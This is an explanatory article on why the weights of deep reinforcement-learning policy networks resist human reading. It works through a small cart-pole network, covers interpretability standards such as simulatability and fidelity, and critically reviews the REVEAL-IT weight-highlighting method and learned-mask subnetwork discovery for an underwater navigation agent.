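# Why people cannot read the weights of large reinforcement-learning networks, and what can be read instead

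## Policy networks, their weights, and what it means for a person to understand them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the agent has learned as many numbers, which training adjusts a little at a time. Researchers used this approach in 2013 to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. In 2016, a program that combined it with a search method beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) covers this history from the first chess programs onward.

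Nobody writes down the rules that such an agent follows. Its makers know how they trained it and can print every number in the network, but they cannot tell from the printout why the agent turned left. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain such behaviour, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in it. Some methods show a person the numbers in the network that matter most for its behaviour. How much a person can do with these numbers depends on what each one is, how many there are, and what counts as understanding them.

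### Agents, policies and Q-functions

LunarLander, a common practice problem, illustrates all the parts of a reinforcement-learning task. The agent steers a small spacecraft that must land softly between two flags. At each step, it receives a state. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) lists the eight numbers in that state: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, the craft's angle, how fast that angle is changing, and two values that show whether each leg is touching the ground. The agent can do nothing or fire the left, main or right engine. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a reward, a single number that scores the step. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward over time, called the return.

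A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It can specify a single action, or it can give each possible action a probability, in which case the action is chosen at random according to those probabilities. A policy network is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs the action or the probabilities.

Other agents take a detour through prediction. The Q-function, written Q(s, a), is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q-learning starts with rough guesses at these values and corrects them after every step:

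Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ makes distant rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in square brackets is the gap between the old guess and a better one that includes a reward the agent has received. A network that estimates these values is a Q-network, and its agent picks the action with the highest estimate. The best-known version is the deep Q-network, or DQN. Reading either design poses much the same problem, since both turn a state into one number per action by the same kind of arithmetic.

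### A network small enough to work by hand

In one example, an agent must balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The network's two inputs are x₁, the tilt of the pole (positive to the right), and x₂, the speed of the tilt. Two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, connect these inputs to the two actions.

A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight on that connection and adds up the products. The hidden neurons then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. With eight weights invented for the example, the whole network is:

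h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 1x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−1x₁ − 3x₂)

left = −1h₁ + 2h₂

right = 1h₁ − 1h₂

Suppose the pole leans right and is slowly swinging back, so that x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.2. Then h₁ = 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 and h₂ = −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1. Pushing left scores −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6 and pushing right scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the cart goes right, back under the pole. In a Q-network, those two scores would be estimated returns. A policy network would apply one more formula, the softmax, to turn them into probabilities of about 79% for right and 21% for left.

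Now suppose the pole is nearly upright but swinging fast to the left, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = −0.5. The sum at the first hidden neuron is −0.3, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the sum at the second is 1.4. Left scores 2.8 and right scores −1.4, so the cart goes left.

The eight weights were the same in both cases because training sets them and they stay fixed afterwards. The values of the hidden neurons, called activations, went from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0 and 1.4, and they will change again with the next state. The four weights connected to h₁ had no effect on the result in the second case, though they largely determined it in the first. What a weight means also depends on other weights. The weight of 2 from tilt to h₁ favours a push to the right when the pole leans right only because h₁ raises the score for right and lowers the score for left. If the signs of those two outgoing weights were swapped,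 the same 2 would favour a push to the left.

### How the count grows

In a fully connected layer, every input connects to every output, so a layer with n inputs and m outputs has n × m weights. (Most networks also add a constant, the bias, at each neuron, for m more numbers.) A lander policy with two hidden layers of w neurons each therefore has 8w weights from the inputs to the first hidden layer, w² between the hidden layers, and 4w from the second hidden layer to the actions.

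| Neurons in each hidden layer | Weights leading in | Weights between hidden layers | Weights leading out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 256 | 1,024 | 128 | 1,408 |
| 64 | 512 | 4,096 | 256 | 4,864 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 512 | 17,920 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 65,536 | 1,024 | 68,608 |

Doubling the width doubles the outer columns and quadruples the middle one, so the middle column makes up more of the total as the network widens. Each further hidden layer adds another w² weights. In the bottom row, the spacecraft still has eight inputs and four engine commands, and only the number of weights to read has changed. Research networks are much larger. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers networks with 2.39 to 80.15 million parameters.

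### One decision or the whole policy

A person may want to know why the cart went left at a particular moment, or how the agent behaves in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call these local and global interpretability. They suggest that local interpretability suits someone who needs a justification for one decision, and global interpretability someone looking for bias or scientific insight. Saulières adds a target between the two, a particular sequence of steps, which is specific to agents that act over time.

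Activations help answer the local question. "The pole was swinging left fast" explains the second push above but is false of the first. Local explanations can also stop holding after a very small change in the input. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the output, may look very different after a change to a single pixel. Weights are appealing largely because the same ones are used in every state, so anyone who could read them would understand the whole policy.

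### What counts as readable

Lipton's strictest test is simulatability. A model passes if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is vague, but human capacity is so limited that the possible meanings differ by only a few orders of magnitude. The test applies to any kind of model. A long enough list of rules fails it, and a compact neural network may be easier to step through than a deep decision tree.

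In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) consider both the size of a whole policy and the work that one decision takes, using file size and computing time as stand-ins for a human reader's effort. They first write each policy out as plain code with every operation visible. One policy for MountainCar, a problem with two input numbers and three actions, consists of three short formulas and a comparison to find the largest result, with six weights and three constants in all. In a decision tree, one decision can take much less work than the size of the tree suggests, because it follows a single path and skips the rest. In a fully connected network, every decision runs through the whole network, apart from neurons at zero.

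Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave the test to 1,000 ordinary people recruited online. They kept the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and confirmed that they had tried. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a yes or no) and a ReLU network with three neurons per hidden layer, at most five inputs and fewer than thirty weights. Participants completed the network's calculation box by box on a form, with the ReLU phrased as "the bigger number of 0 and Updated Total". Guessing would have been right half the time. For the network, 556 of the 930 reached the correct output, compared with 717 for the tree, and some people needed more than half an hour.

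Participants did worse on the follow-up question. Slack and colleagues changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer, showing the earlier calculations but providing no boxes for redoing them. For the network, 499 participants answered correctly, which is statistically no better than guessing; for the tree, 719 did. These were lay people paid a small fee, and an engineer would surely do better. Still, they had every weight in front of them and had just used each one. Evidently, people can carry out a calculation without knowing what its result depends on, and an overseer of a policy needs that knowledge.

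Lipton's other standard, decomposability, comes closer to that. It requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. A node in a medical decision tree, such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150", can meet it. Weights are harder to explain, even in simple models. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or weak immunity. Neural networks add hidden neurons that nobody named. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) applies both of Lipton's standards to policy networks and concludes that single neurons are a poor unit for understanding large ones, because there are so many and because one neuron rarely means anything in isolation. A weight is an even poorer unit, since it is only one of many connections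 into such a neuron.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic unit of an explanation a cognitive chunk. They propose asking what form an explanation's chunks take, how many there are, how they are organised and how they combine. The pole network has eight weights, or two chunks if someone works out that h₁ roughly tracks a fall to the right and h₂ a swing to the left. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the old finding that people can handle about seven such items at once, give or take two. Two named neurons are well within that limit, and eight bare weights are close to it.

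Chunks also take effort to learn. In controlled experiments, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, found that newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeated mentions of the same variable did. Grouping weights under a name helps only if it saves the reader more effort than learning the name takes.

### Short and wrong

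All of these standards concern the reader. None of them asks whether the explanation is true of the network, and for that the field uses fidelity, which *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines as the extent to which an explanatory model accurately imitates the original. For policies that choose among separate actions, Qian and colleagues compute it as a share of states:

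F = (number of states where explanation and policy choose the same action) ÷ (number of states tested)

Their lander experiments show that a readable explanation can badly misrepresent an agent. They fitted a one-line formula to the choices of a DQN agent. The formula starts from 2.18, subtracts 1.19 times the altitude, 0.938 times the horizontal velocity and so on through the eight inputs, then rounds to the nearest action number. Anyone with a calculator can simulate it, and every input has a physical meaning. When the formula controlled the lander, its return was −1,471.0% of the agent's. The flaw is in the formula's form, which treats the main engine (action 2) as a halfway point between the left engine (action 1) and the right engine (action 3).

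High agreement does not guarantee similar performance either. A decision tree that matched the same agent on 78.0% of states kept only 45.6% of its return, while a logistic regression that matched on 73.0% earned 198.4%. The share of matching states counts a harmless moment high above the ground as much as the last second before touchdown. Qian and colleagues therefore rank return above fidelity. That makes sense for someone who wants a replacement policy, but the logistic regression is a problem as an explanation, because a copy that earns nearly twice as much as the original is plainly doing something else.

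Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. Even near-perfect agreement would cover only the model's outputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself relied on race. Rudin argues that because race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, the formula could have matched COMPAS's outputs even if COMPAS did not use race. *How do I fool you?* (2019) argues more generally that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can hide a model's faults, because correlated inputs can stand in for one another.

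*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study of robot policies that write out their reasoning before they move, distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic faithfulness. An observer can judge behavioural faithfulness from the record of what a policy wrote and did. Mechanistic faithfulness means that the stated reasons help cause the action, and checking it requires controlled interventions.

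Fidelity is the strongest argument for weights. They are the mechanism, so a complete list of them has perfect fidelity in every sense, but it is unreadable. The lander formula is readable but false. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes the same tension in written explanations, where a longer text captures more detail but may exhaust the reader. Highlighting methods are meant to ease this tension by showing only some of the network's own numbers. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) give a reason for caution in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Sparsity is often one ingredient of interpretability, but an image classifier that used only a few pixels would be very sparse and hardly easier to understand. This leaves the question of whether it helps to show a person only the important weights.

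## Highlighting the weights that training changed

One way to pick out the important weights is to track which ones change during training. Ao, Khan and colleagues (2024) built an explanation method, *REVEAL-IT*, on this idea. They argue that an agent's success or failure is easier to understand from how it learned than from any single action. REVEAL-IT draws the policy network with the most important weight changes marked for a person to inspect, and it also uses the record of changes to choose what the agent should practise next. The experiments mostly measure how well this way of choosing practice works.

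### Recording what a sub-task changed

Ao and colleagues designed REVEAL-IT for long tasks made up of sub-tasks. Heating an apple, for instance, involves finding the apple, picking it up and opening the microwave. Training begins with a random sequence of sub-tasks, and the agent practises each one with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The policy appears as a node-link diagram, with circles for neurons and lines for weights. After each sub-task, the program stores how much each weight changed, |new weight − old weight|. Suppose that, in the pole-balancing network of the previous section, a round of practice changes the weight connecting swing speed to h₂ from −3 to −2.5, while the other seven weights barely change. The diagram then shows one thick line, for the change of 0.5.

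The stored number has no sign, so that diagram doesn't show whether a weight rose or fell. A move from −3 to −3.5 would produce the same line, but it would make h₂ more sensitive to swing speed instead of less. Later diagrams also leave out any weight that reached a good value early and stayed there, however much the policy relies on it.

The size of a change also doesn't show how much it matters. If the two weights leading into h₁ doubled, from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2, and the two leading out halved, from −1 and 1 to −0.5 and 0.5, the changes would cancel and the network would give exactly the same scores in every state. The diagram would still show four changes, one of them four times as large as the change to h₂. Training would hardly ever make changes that cancel exactly, but it can make changes that partly cancel, and readers cannot detect these from line thickness alone.

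### Predicting the gain

REVEAL-IT therefore does not rely on size alone. It passes the diagrams to graph neural networks, which are networks that take a graph as input. Each node repeatedly collects numbers from its neighbours and uses them to update its own. The first of these networks, the predictor, receives the graph of all observed changes, G_O, and estimates how much the agent has just improved at the sub-task. Ao and colleagues call this improvement learning progress:

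P(task, πₜ) = R(task, πₜ) − R(task, πₜ₋₁)

Here πₜ is the policy after update t, and R is its expected return on that task. If practice raises the return on "put apple" from 0.30 to 0.45 and the return on "open microwave" from 0.90 to 0.91 (invented numbers), the learning progress is 0.15 for "put apple" and 0.01 for "open microwave". The agent still has something to learn about putting down apples but has almost finished learning to open microwaves.

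The program then uses these predictions to reorder the training. With a small probability ε, it draws the next sequence of sub-tasks at random, and otherwise it favours those with the highest predicted gain. The predictor is unreliable at first because it has little data, so Ao and colleagues start with random sequences and rely more on its estimates as data accumulate. They acknowledge that a theoretical guarantee for this method would be hard to provide.

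### Splitting the graph

A second graph network, the explainer, chooses what to highlight. It divides the observed changes into two parts:

G_O = G_X + ΔG

G_X contains the changes that matter and ΔG contains the rest. The idea comes from research on explaining graph networks themselves. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, illustrate it with a network that predicts people's hobbies from their friendships. If the network predicts that someone will play basketball, the explanation is a small part of the friendship graph, made up of friends who enjoy ball games. GNNExplainer looks for the subgraph G_S that shares the most information with the prediction Y:

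MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

H measures uncertainty. The first term is fixed once training ends, so the best subgraph is the one that leaves the least uncertainty in the network's prediction when the network is given only that subgraph. Trying every subgraph is impractical because a graph with n edges has 2ⁿ of them. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts these values together by gradient descent, with a penalty for keeping too much of the graph. It then drops the edges with low values. According to *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024), explainers of this type commonly keep the k edges with the highest values.

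GNNExplainer learns a new mask for each prediction, while a later method, PGExplainer, trains one network to score edges across many predictions. Ao and colleagues train their explainer with PGExplainer's loss because they want to find changes that matter over many evaluations of the agent. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) notes that PGExplainer simplifies the search by treating the choice of each edge as independent of the others. This assumption fits a policy network poorly, because the effect of a weight into a neuron depends on the weights out of it. Ying and colleagues warn that even in ordinary graphs, some edges matter only in combination.

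REVEAL-IT produces the final picture by removing edges that score below a threshold and keeping the largest connected piece. It uses the highest threshold that leaves a piece of at least size K_M, which the user chooses. A small explanation therefore reflects the choice of K_M and is not evidence that the policy depends on only a few weights.

*MixupExplainer* (Zhang, Luo and Wei, 2023) identifies a further weakness in this family of methods. A graph network is trained on whole graphs, and a fragment cut from one of them may be unlike anything it was trained on. Its prediction for the fragment can then be wrong even if the fragment contains everything relevant. The paper's method joins the fragment to the unimportant part of another, randomly chosen graph before running the network on it, which improved a standard score for explanation quality by up to 35.5%. The same concern applies to a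 policy diagram, because a handful of weight changes is very different from the thousands that a real update produces.

### Active neurons as the answer key

The explainer also needs examples of correct answers. Ao and colleagues obtain them by running the policy after training and tagging the neurons that become active. The explainer then learns to highlight changes connected to the tagged neurons. The policy uses ReLUs in its first and third layers because a ReLU neuron is clearly either active or at zero. The active neurons shift as the policy improves, but Ao and colleagues do not think this threatens the explainer's stability.

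A neuron's activity is a weak sign of its importance. In the first pole example, h₁ was 0.8 and h₂ was 0.1, so both would get a tag. But without h₂, the scores would be −0.8 for left and 0.8 for right, and the cart would still go right. In the second example, h₁ was zero and would get no tag, even though a large positive value could have reversed the decision. Tags show only which neurons were active, so finding out which ones the decision depended on requires changing their values.

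This also limits the paper's check on the explainer, which measures how far the neurons attached to highlighted changes overlap with the neurons active in successful runs. The explainer was trained on tags for active neurons, so a high overlap mainly shows that it learned its labels. Ao and colleagues instead take a high overlap to mean that the explainer has located the parts of the policy behind the agent's abilities.

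In the same test, an explainer trained beforehand on other task sequences in the same environment did worse than one trained alongside the agent. The changes worth highlighting apparently depend on each agent's training history, so a reader who had learned to interpret one agent's diagrams might have to start again with the next.

### Household tasks and simulated robots

The main experiment uses ALFWorld, a collection of simulated household tasks. The agent sees a room and issues commands such as "open safe 1" or "heat egg 1 with microwave 1". A task may involve more than ten objects and take a human expert over thirty steps. The agent has two networks, a critic that estimates returns and an actor that chooses actions. The diagrams show only the actor, which has four layers of 64 neurons.

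With REVEAL-IT, the agent completed 80% of its tasks. An agent trained with plain PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm) completed 4%, and four vision-language models from 2023 completed between 4% and 22%. In earlier work, humans completed 91%. The REVEAL-IT agent's success rate ranged from 66% on pick-and-place tasks to 90% on cleaning tasks.

It is hard to tell how much of the jump from 4% to 80% comes from the weight graphs. Ao and colleagues say that training directly on the full tasks is inefficient, so breaking them into sub-tasks may account for much of the improvement. Their comparison table does not include an agent that practises the same sub-tasks in random order, or one that repeats whichever sub-task produced the largest recent gain. A program can calculate that gain from returns, without reading the weights.

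In the published algorithm, the predictor's estimates determine the order of the sub-tasks, and the step that chooses the sub-tasks does not use the highlighted subgraph. Ao and colleagues nevertheless credit the explainer with improving that order.

Ao and colleagues also tested REVEAL-IT on six control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test problems, most of which involve simulated robots. They combined it with PPO, A2C (advantage actor-critic) and a basic policy-gradient method. The table gives the change in final reward, calculated from these results.

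| Task | With PPO | With A2C | With policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | +4.1% | +13.2% | +23.3% |
| Hopper | −6.5% | +17.7% | −9.5% |
| InvertedPendulum | +1.8% | −3.6% | −5.2% |
| Reacher | −9.0% | −5.6% | +15.6% |
| Swimmer | +3.4% | −30.3% | +12.4% |
| Walker | +6.6% | +19.8% | +20.8% |

Reward rose in eleven of the eighteen cases and fell in seven. Only HalfCheetah and Walker improved with all three algorithms. The agents with REVEAL-IT trained for 800,000 steps with A2C and 900,000 with the other two algorithms, while the plain versions trained for a million. A higher reward after fewer steps is a gain in efficiency, but a lower reward is ambiguous, since the plain algorithm might also have scored lower if it had stopped early. Ao and colleagues don't report how much results vary from run to run, so differences of a few per cent mean little. They say it is "clear" that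 REVEAL-IT makes learning easier in several environments, but this holds for two of them and is doubtful for the rest.

### Eight neurons out of 256

Ao and colleagues wanted their drawing to handle networks "large enough to solve complex tasks" and let users inspect the weights, inputs and outputs of single neurons. They chose a node-link diagram and conceded its one drawback, that large networks produce "a dense mass of edges between layers". They adapted an earlier tool, made for image networks, that can hide some of a neuron's connections.

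Their own actor is already large in this sense. Three sets of 64 × 64 weights connect its four layers, for a total of 12,288 weights, not counting those for the inputs and outputs. A route through the network passes through one neuron in each layer, so there are 64⁴ routes, or about 16.8 million.

User studies suggest that people have trouble following much smaller diagrams. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of such studies, found that researchers had rarely studied these limits directly. Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues did so in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (2020). They asked 22 people with a background in computer science to find the shortest path between two marked nodes in diagrams of 25 to 175 nodes. With six edges per node, participants failed more than half the trials once a diagram had 50 nodes or more. With two edges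 per node, this happened above 100 nodes. Measurements of brain activity showed that mental effort rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell, probably because participants had given up.

The ALFWorld actor has 256 neurons and 48 connections per neuron, eight times the highest density in that experiment. The comparison is loose, because a policy network has orderly layers and its reader looks for the routes that carry a strong signal rather than the shortest ones. This is probably harder, since the reader has to compare the thickness of lines as well as follow them.

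The published figure stays legible by showing only the eight connected neurons with the largest weight changes, about 3% of the actor's neurons. Eight neurons in a layered network can have at most 16 connections between them, or 0.13% of the 12,288. The final selection is based on size of change, which the cancelling example showed to be an unreliable measure. A similar figure for a much larger policy would have to omit an even greater share or be much bigger.

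Ao and colleagues conclude from these diagrams that the neurons with the largest changes overlap more with the neurons active during evaluation late in training, and that related sub-tasks share neurons. They attribute the visible overlap between "open microwave 1" and "take apple 1 from microwave 1" to the need to know where the microwave is.

The highlighted lines show that the two sub-tasks share neurons, but the idea that those neurons handle the microwave comes from the sub-tasks' names. The neurons could just as well handle approaching any large appliance, or a movement that both sub-tasks require. Someone could test the microwave explanation by switching those neurons off and checking whether the agent fails at both sub-tasks but still completes others that don't involve the microwave.

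### Better training without a reader

Ao and colleagues did not run a user study, either in the main experiments or in the appendices, so they did not test whether people could use the diagrams to answer questions about the agent. The success rate in ALFWorld would have improved just as much without the diagrams, because the predictor passed its estimates directly to the program that chose the sub-tasks.

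In the appendix, Ao and colleagues come close to acknowledging this. They write that training a policy takes millions of updates and that the drawings yield no meaningful conclusions without a capable interpreter. They use the graph network as that interpreter. This is a reasonable way to use the information in the weights, but it leaves open what a person learns from the result.

The easiest part of REVEAL-IT to read is a chart of how often each type of sub-task appeared. "Put" was the most common at the start. "Look", "pick" and "find" then became more frequent, and later gave way to skills such as cleaning and heating. The order makes sense, because an agent has to find an object before heating it. A trainer could learn something useful from this chart without looking at the weights.

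*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) classifies tests of explanations by how each defines understanding. Besides fidelity and simulatability, its list includes satisfaction ratings, in which people report whether they feel they understand. REVEAL-IT's success rates are closer to the test the paper proposes than to any of these. In that test, a developer receives a broken agent and an explanation, tries to repair the agent, and is scored on how well it then performs.

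Unlike the REVEAL-IT experiments, their design requires the developer to use the explanation to work out what is wrong, and it includes a control group that gets the same broken agent with no explanation. The score therefore reflects what the explanation adds. Rachum and colleagues have published only the design so far, and the developer is by default an AI coding agent, whose success might not carry over to people.

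Tests with human readers are feasible too. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which non-experts tried to find the flaw in a Space Invaders agent that could not see the position of its own ship. When participants saw altered game scenes showing what would have changed the agent's choice, the share who found the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. A similar study of REVEAL-IT could test whether people given the weight diagrams find a fault hidden in the household agent more often than people given only the chart of sub-tasks.

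Even a good result there would not show that the highlighted weights produce the agent's behavior. Someone would also have to remove the other weights and test what the agent can still do.

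## Finding the weights that one task needs

A learned mask carries out this kind of removal. It assigns a zero or a one to each weight, and the weights marked zero are removed from the network. Researchers can then test whether the remaining subnetwork can still do the task. In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) trained masks for a Q-network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards different species. The subnetwork for each species contains about two thirds of the network, but they found that only about 1.5% of the weights differentiate between the tasks.

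### One network for several species

The Q-network comes from a companion project, *Contextual Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Reef Monitoring* (2026), in which Laux, Liu and colleagues trained a single agent to survey a reef for whichever species its operator wants, instead of one agent per species. In their simulator, HoloOcean, 500 organisms of four types lie on the seabed. The vehicle can move forward, reverse, turn left or right, or do nothing. It earns 1,000 points for finding every organism of the wanted type and loses 1,000 for straying too far from its starting point.

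The network receives 44 numbers about the state, such as the vehicle's position, its velocity and the organisms nearby. Seven more numbers describe the task. Three of them give the water current, and the other four are switches, one per species. During training, the switch for the wanted species was 1 and the others were 0, an arrangement known as one-hot encoding. Two hidden layers of 128 neurons lead to the five actions, so the number of weights is

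51 × 128 + 128 × 128 + 128 × 5 = 23,552

(The parts of the state that Laux and colleagues list add up to 43 numbers, not 44, but one input changes the total by only 128.)

Liu and colleagues first tried their method in MiniGrid, a simple grid world where the agent collects objects of a given colour. The agent's network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Laux and colleagues do not give the length of its input, so the exact number of weights cannot be calculated.

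### How training produces a mask

The trained weights stay frozen. Liu and colleagues give each weight wᵢ one new trainable number, its logit lᵢ. A sigmoid function squeezes the logit into the range from 0 to 1, and a threshold turns the result into a mask value:

pᵢ = σ(lᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ))

mᵢ = 1 if pᵢ > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

masked weight = wᵢ × mᵢ

Since σ(0) is 0.5, a weight stays in the network exactly when its logit is positive. The logits start as small random numbers around zero, so the first mask removes about half the weights. The biases have no mask, so they always stay.

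Training adjusts the logits to reduce a loss with two parts:

L = average of (Q(s, a) − Q_masked(s, a))² + λ × (sum of all pᵢ)

The first part is the squared difference between the full network's Q-values and the subnetwork's, over states sampled with one species' switch on. The second part is a penalty for keeping weights, with its strength set by λ. A separate run produces the mask for each species.

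The threshold creates a problem for gradient descent, which works by asking how the loss responds to a tiny change in each logit. A tiny change almost never flips a mask value, so the answer would nearly always be zero and the Q-value error could not guide the logits. The straight-through estimator gets around this by using the hard 0 or 1 to compute the Q-values but the smooth σ(lᵢ) to compute the gradient. Liu and colleagues write the masked weight as

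wᵢ × ([mᵢ − σ(lᵢ)]_stop + σ(lᵢ))

The two sigmoid terms cancel, so the value is still wᵢ × mᵢ. But the program treats the bracket marked "stop" as a constant when it differentiates, so the gradient with respect to the logit comes only from the last term.

### One weight, worked through

The pole-balancing network from earlier can serve as a small Q-network. In its first example, h₁ was 0.8, h₂ was 0.1 and the score for pushing right was 0.7. If the weight of 1 from h₁ to "right" has a logit of −0.1 and all the other weights stay in place, then p = σ(−0.1) = 0.475. This is below the threshold, so m = 0 and the weight is removed. The score for right falls from 0.7 to −0.1, and the squared error is 0.8² = 0.64.

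Bringing the weight back would reduce that error at a rate of 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28, where the first 0.8 is the error and the second is the activation of h₁. The price pulls the other way at a rate of λ, here 0.1. Both effects pass through the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p) = 0.249:

gradient = (−1.28 + 0.1) × 0.249 = −0.294

With a learning rate of 0.5, the logit rises by 0.147, to 0.047. This makes p = 0.512, so the weight is back in the network.

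If λ had been above 1.28, the logit would have fallen and the weight would have stayed out. Whether a weight counts as needed therefore depends on λ as well as on the network. It can also depend on when training stops, because the weight keeps switching in and out. Once the weight is back, the error in this state is zero and only the penalty acts on the logit, which falls below zero again after four more steps. In a full network, errors from other missing weights also affect each logit, so the switching would be less regular.

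*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) traces the estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and calls it clearly biased, meaning that even on average it does not give the true gradient. It has the right sign with a single layer of neurons, but this is not guaranteed in deeper networks. It often works well anyway, including in *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026), which used it to fit simulations of random events.

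### An earlier study that found little sharing

Liu and colleagues adapted their method from *Are Neural Nets Modular?* by Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), who trained masks on networks for arithmetic, language and image tasks. In Liu and colleagues' version, each weight starts with a 90% chance of being kept, and training draws a new random mask at every step. Even a weight that will probably be kept is sometimes absent, so training keeps measuring how much worse the network performs without it.

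Csordás and colleagues trained a network to add two separate pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. The network largely learned addition twice, although it could have used the same weights for both sums. The mask for the first pair left a subnetwork that was right 100% of the time on that pair and 1% of the time on the second, which is no better than guessing. When they inverted the mask, keeping only the weights it had removed, accuracy was 20% on the first pair and 94% on the second.

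They concluded that sharing depends more on where a task's inputs and outputs are than on how similar the tasks are. The underwater tasks have the same state inputs and five outputs, so their subnetworks would probably overlap heavily even if the tasks had less in common.

### What the masks kept

The weights kept for different tasks overlapped heavily. The table gives the percentages that Liu and colleagues report, with counts calculated from them for the 23,552 weights of the HoloOcean network. The percentages for weights kept for at least one task and for weights shared by some tasks were calculated by subtraction.

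| Weights | MiniGrid | HoloOcean | HoloOcean count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed for every task | 12.82% of all | 33.37% of all | 7,859 |
| Kept for at least one task | 87.18% of all | 66.63% of all | 15,693 |
| Shared by all tasks | 96.84% of kept | 98.23% of kept | 15,415 |
| Shared by some tasks | 1.58% of kept | 0.32% of kept | 51 |
| Task-specific | 1.58% of kept | 1.45% of kept | 227 |
| Task-specific and attached to the task inputs | 81.25% of task-specific | 85.46% of task-specific | 194 |

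Each subnetwork consists of weights that were sufficient for one task. The subnetwork for crabs contains the 15,415 shared weights plus any others the crab mask kept. Every species' subnetwork has between 15,415 and 15,693 weights, or 65% to 67% of the network. In MiniGrid, the range is 84% to 87%.

The 227 task-specific weights distinguish the tasks. They make up about 1% of the full network and could not steer the vehicle by themselves. Liu and colleagues confuse the weights that only one task uses with the subnetwork that performs the task when they write that "each task utilizes only a small subset of the overall network capacity". This is true only of the task-specific weights.

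A mask trained to preserve the agent's choices instead of its Q-values could probably leave out more weights. The loss penalizes any difference from the original Q-values, but the agent's choice depends only on which action has the highest Q-value. Subtracting 5 from every Q-value would add 25 to the squared error without changing any action.

The share of removed weights also depends on λ, and Liu and colleagues do not report its value. To set it, Csordás and colleagues train a mask on the full task, raise the penalty until performance starts to drop, and then lower it until the subnetwork performs adequately, for instance at more than 95% of the original level. They warn that too weak a penalty can make tasks seem to share more weights than they do. Liu and colleagues argue that the shared weights are largely non-redundant, because training would otherwise have removed them. This holds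 only if λ was high enough to remove redundant weights.

### Why the task inputs stand out

The task-specific weights are concentrated among those leaving the seven task inputs. Of these 896 weights, 194 (22%) are task-specific, compared with only 33 (0.15%) of the other 22,656 weights in the network. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses the task inputs to tell the tasks apart.

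The network surely uses the species switches to some extent, since no other input identifies the species to look for. But the method would produce a pattern like this almost automatically. While the crab mask is in training, the shell switch is always 0, so the weights leading out of it are multiplied by 0 and don't affect the Q-values. The error never pushes the logits of those weights up, and the penalty for keeping weights steadily pushes them down, so the crab mask drops them. The shell mask drops the weights from the crab switch for the same reason. Any weight from a species switch that survives does so in only one mask and therefore counts as task-specific.

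The number of surviving weights is more informative than their location. If the crab switch didn't affect the estimated returns, training would tend to remove its weights from the crab mask too. The switch stays at 1 throughout the crab task, so its weights act like extra biases, each shifting the point at which a hidden neuron becomes active. The rest of the network can then process the same state slightly differently for each species.

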